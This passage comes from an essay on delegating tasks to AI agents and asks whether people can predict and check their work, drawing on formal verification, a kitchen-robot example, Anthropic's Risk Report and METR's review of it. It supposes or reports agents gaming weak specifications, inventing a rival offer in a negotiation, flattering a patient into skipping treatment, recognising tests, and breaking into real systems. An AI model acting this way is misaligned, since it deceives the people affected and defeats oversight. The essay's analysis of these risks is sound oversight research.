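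Each proof covers only its stated property. One set of proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input is below a set size. These proofs rule out a common and dangerous kind of fault, but they do not show that the library gives correct results or that a program with larger inputs is safe.

Someone therefore has to decide which properties matter. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list counts as ordered. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, which is easy to forget because it is so obvious to people. Kleppmann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, the hard part will become defining these requirements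 correctly.

AI can also help translate requirements from ordinary language into formal properties. Wang, Farrell and colleagues, in *Supporting Formal Software Verification with Large Language Models*, note that this is hard to automate. They combined a language model with a verification program and tested the combination on nine systems from the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. But the verification program cannot check whether the model's translation captures what the engineers meant. Unless a person reads the formal version, the principal is again relying on the agent's understanding of an instruction.

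The householder might ask for a proof that the fridge never contains anything past its date, but the kitchen robot could satisfy this by emptying the fridge. The householder could add that the robot must never throw out anything belonging to the flatmate, but a proof about software can show only that the robot never discards an item that its records list as the flatmate's. If the records are wrong, the robot can throw out the flatmate's medicine even though the proof is valid. A formal check thus moves the need for understanding to the person who states the property and to whatever connects the program to the world.

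### Work that no checker can grade

For many delegated tasks, nobody can state a property that settles whether the work is good. Advice is one example, because its results depend partly on luck and may take years to appear. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 independent decisions to distinguish an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right half the time. A person who asks an agent about mortgages, careers or medical treatment will not make that many such decisions in a lifetime. A company that gives the same agent to millions of people could collect enough cases, but only if it tracked how those decisions turned out.

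Someone who delegates a negotiation sees the result but not the other deals that were possible. Suppose the robot buys a second-hand fridge for $300 from a seller who would have accepted $220. The householder may be delighted with the price without knowing it could have been lower. They also cannot tell from the price whether the robot misled the seller, for example by inventing a rival offer. Transcripts could reveal some lies, but only to a reader who knew enough to recognise them.

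Care is even harder to check because people also want it to be given in a certain way. If the robot looks after the flatmate during an illness, a log can show that the robot brought the tablets on time, but not whether it noticed that the flatmate was frightened or left them some privacy. The flatmate's rating would help, but people who are ill or dependent may be reluctant to complain. An agent trained to earn high ratings might also learn to please the flatmate in ways that do them no good, such as agreeing that they can skip an unpleasant treatment.

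When people delegate work to one another and cannot check the result, they look at the delegate's motives, training and professional duties. A patient who cannot judge a nurse's technique may still have good reason to think the nurse wants patients to recover. Whether people can do the same with an AI agent depends on how much anyone can find out about its motives.

### What outsiders can rule out

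AI companies have the best access to evidence about whether people can predict and check their systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe because of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what the company intends. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in every context. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

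Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

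Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. A deeper investigation might have been more reassuring, or less. They do not claim that the models have bad motives, only that the evidence could not rule this out. But the difference between good motives and a current lack of dangerous abilities matters to someone choosing an agent to care for a sick flatmate, because an agent does not need extraordinary abilities to neglect a patient.

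Reassurance based on a system's limited abilities also weakens as those abilities grow, and METR had already been unable to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities by testing alone. Outsiders depend on companies for the rest of the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information from competitors. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so more access would not have settled everything.

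Even an agent's past behaviour can be hard to check. To find cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises, Anthropic first used AI agents to search for the relevant records and scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident only in August, after gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, which were too many for any team of people to read. The wider search found no other incidents as serious, but confidence in that result depends partly on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

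### Four tasks compared

The four tasks below differ in how well people can predict an agent's success and how well they can check its work.

| Task | Can people predict success? | Can people check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem that someone has stated formally | Poorly, since nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it | Almost perfectly, if the formal statement is the right one |
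| Writing code that runs AI models for users | Fairly well on average, since most attempts fail without help | Well for whatever the tests or proofs cover |
| Monitoring a training run | Fairly well on average, since most attempts succeed | Only in part, since an engineer can investigate an alarm but may never learn of a problem that the agent missed |
| Looking after a sick flatmate | Poorly, since each patient is different and a few good days reveal little | Poorly, since much of what matters leaves no record |

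People can safely give the theorem to an agent that shares only a formal language with them, even though they can't predict whether it will succeed, because a failed attempt wastes only time and money. They can't predict or check the flatmate's care well, so they have to depend much more on the agent's understanding of people and on its motives, about which outsiders can currently establish little.

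In the two middle rows, the agent with the better record may be the more dangerous one. When a coding agent fails, good tests will usually reveal it before anyone uses the code. An agent that monitors training runs fails much less often, but when it misses a problem, its report looks the same as if nothing were wrong.
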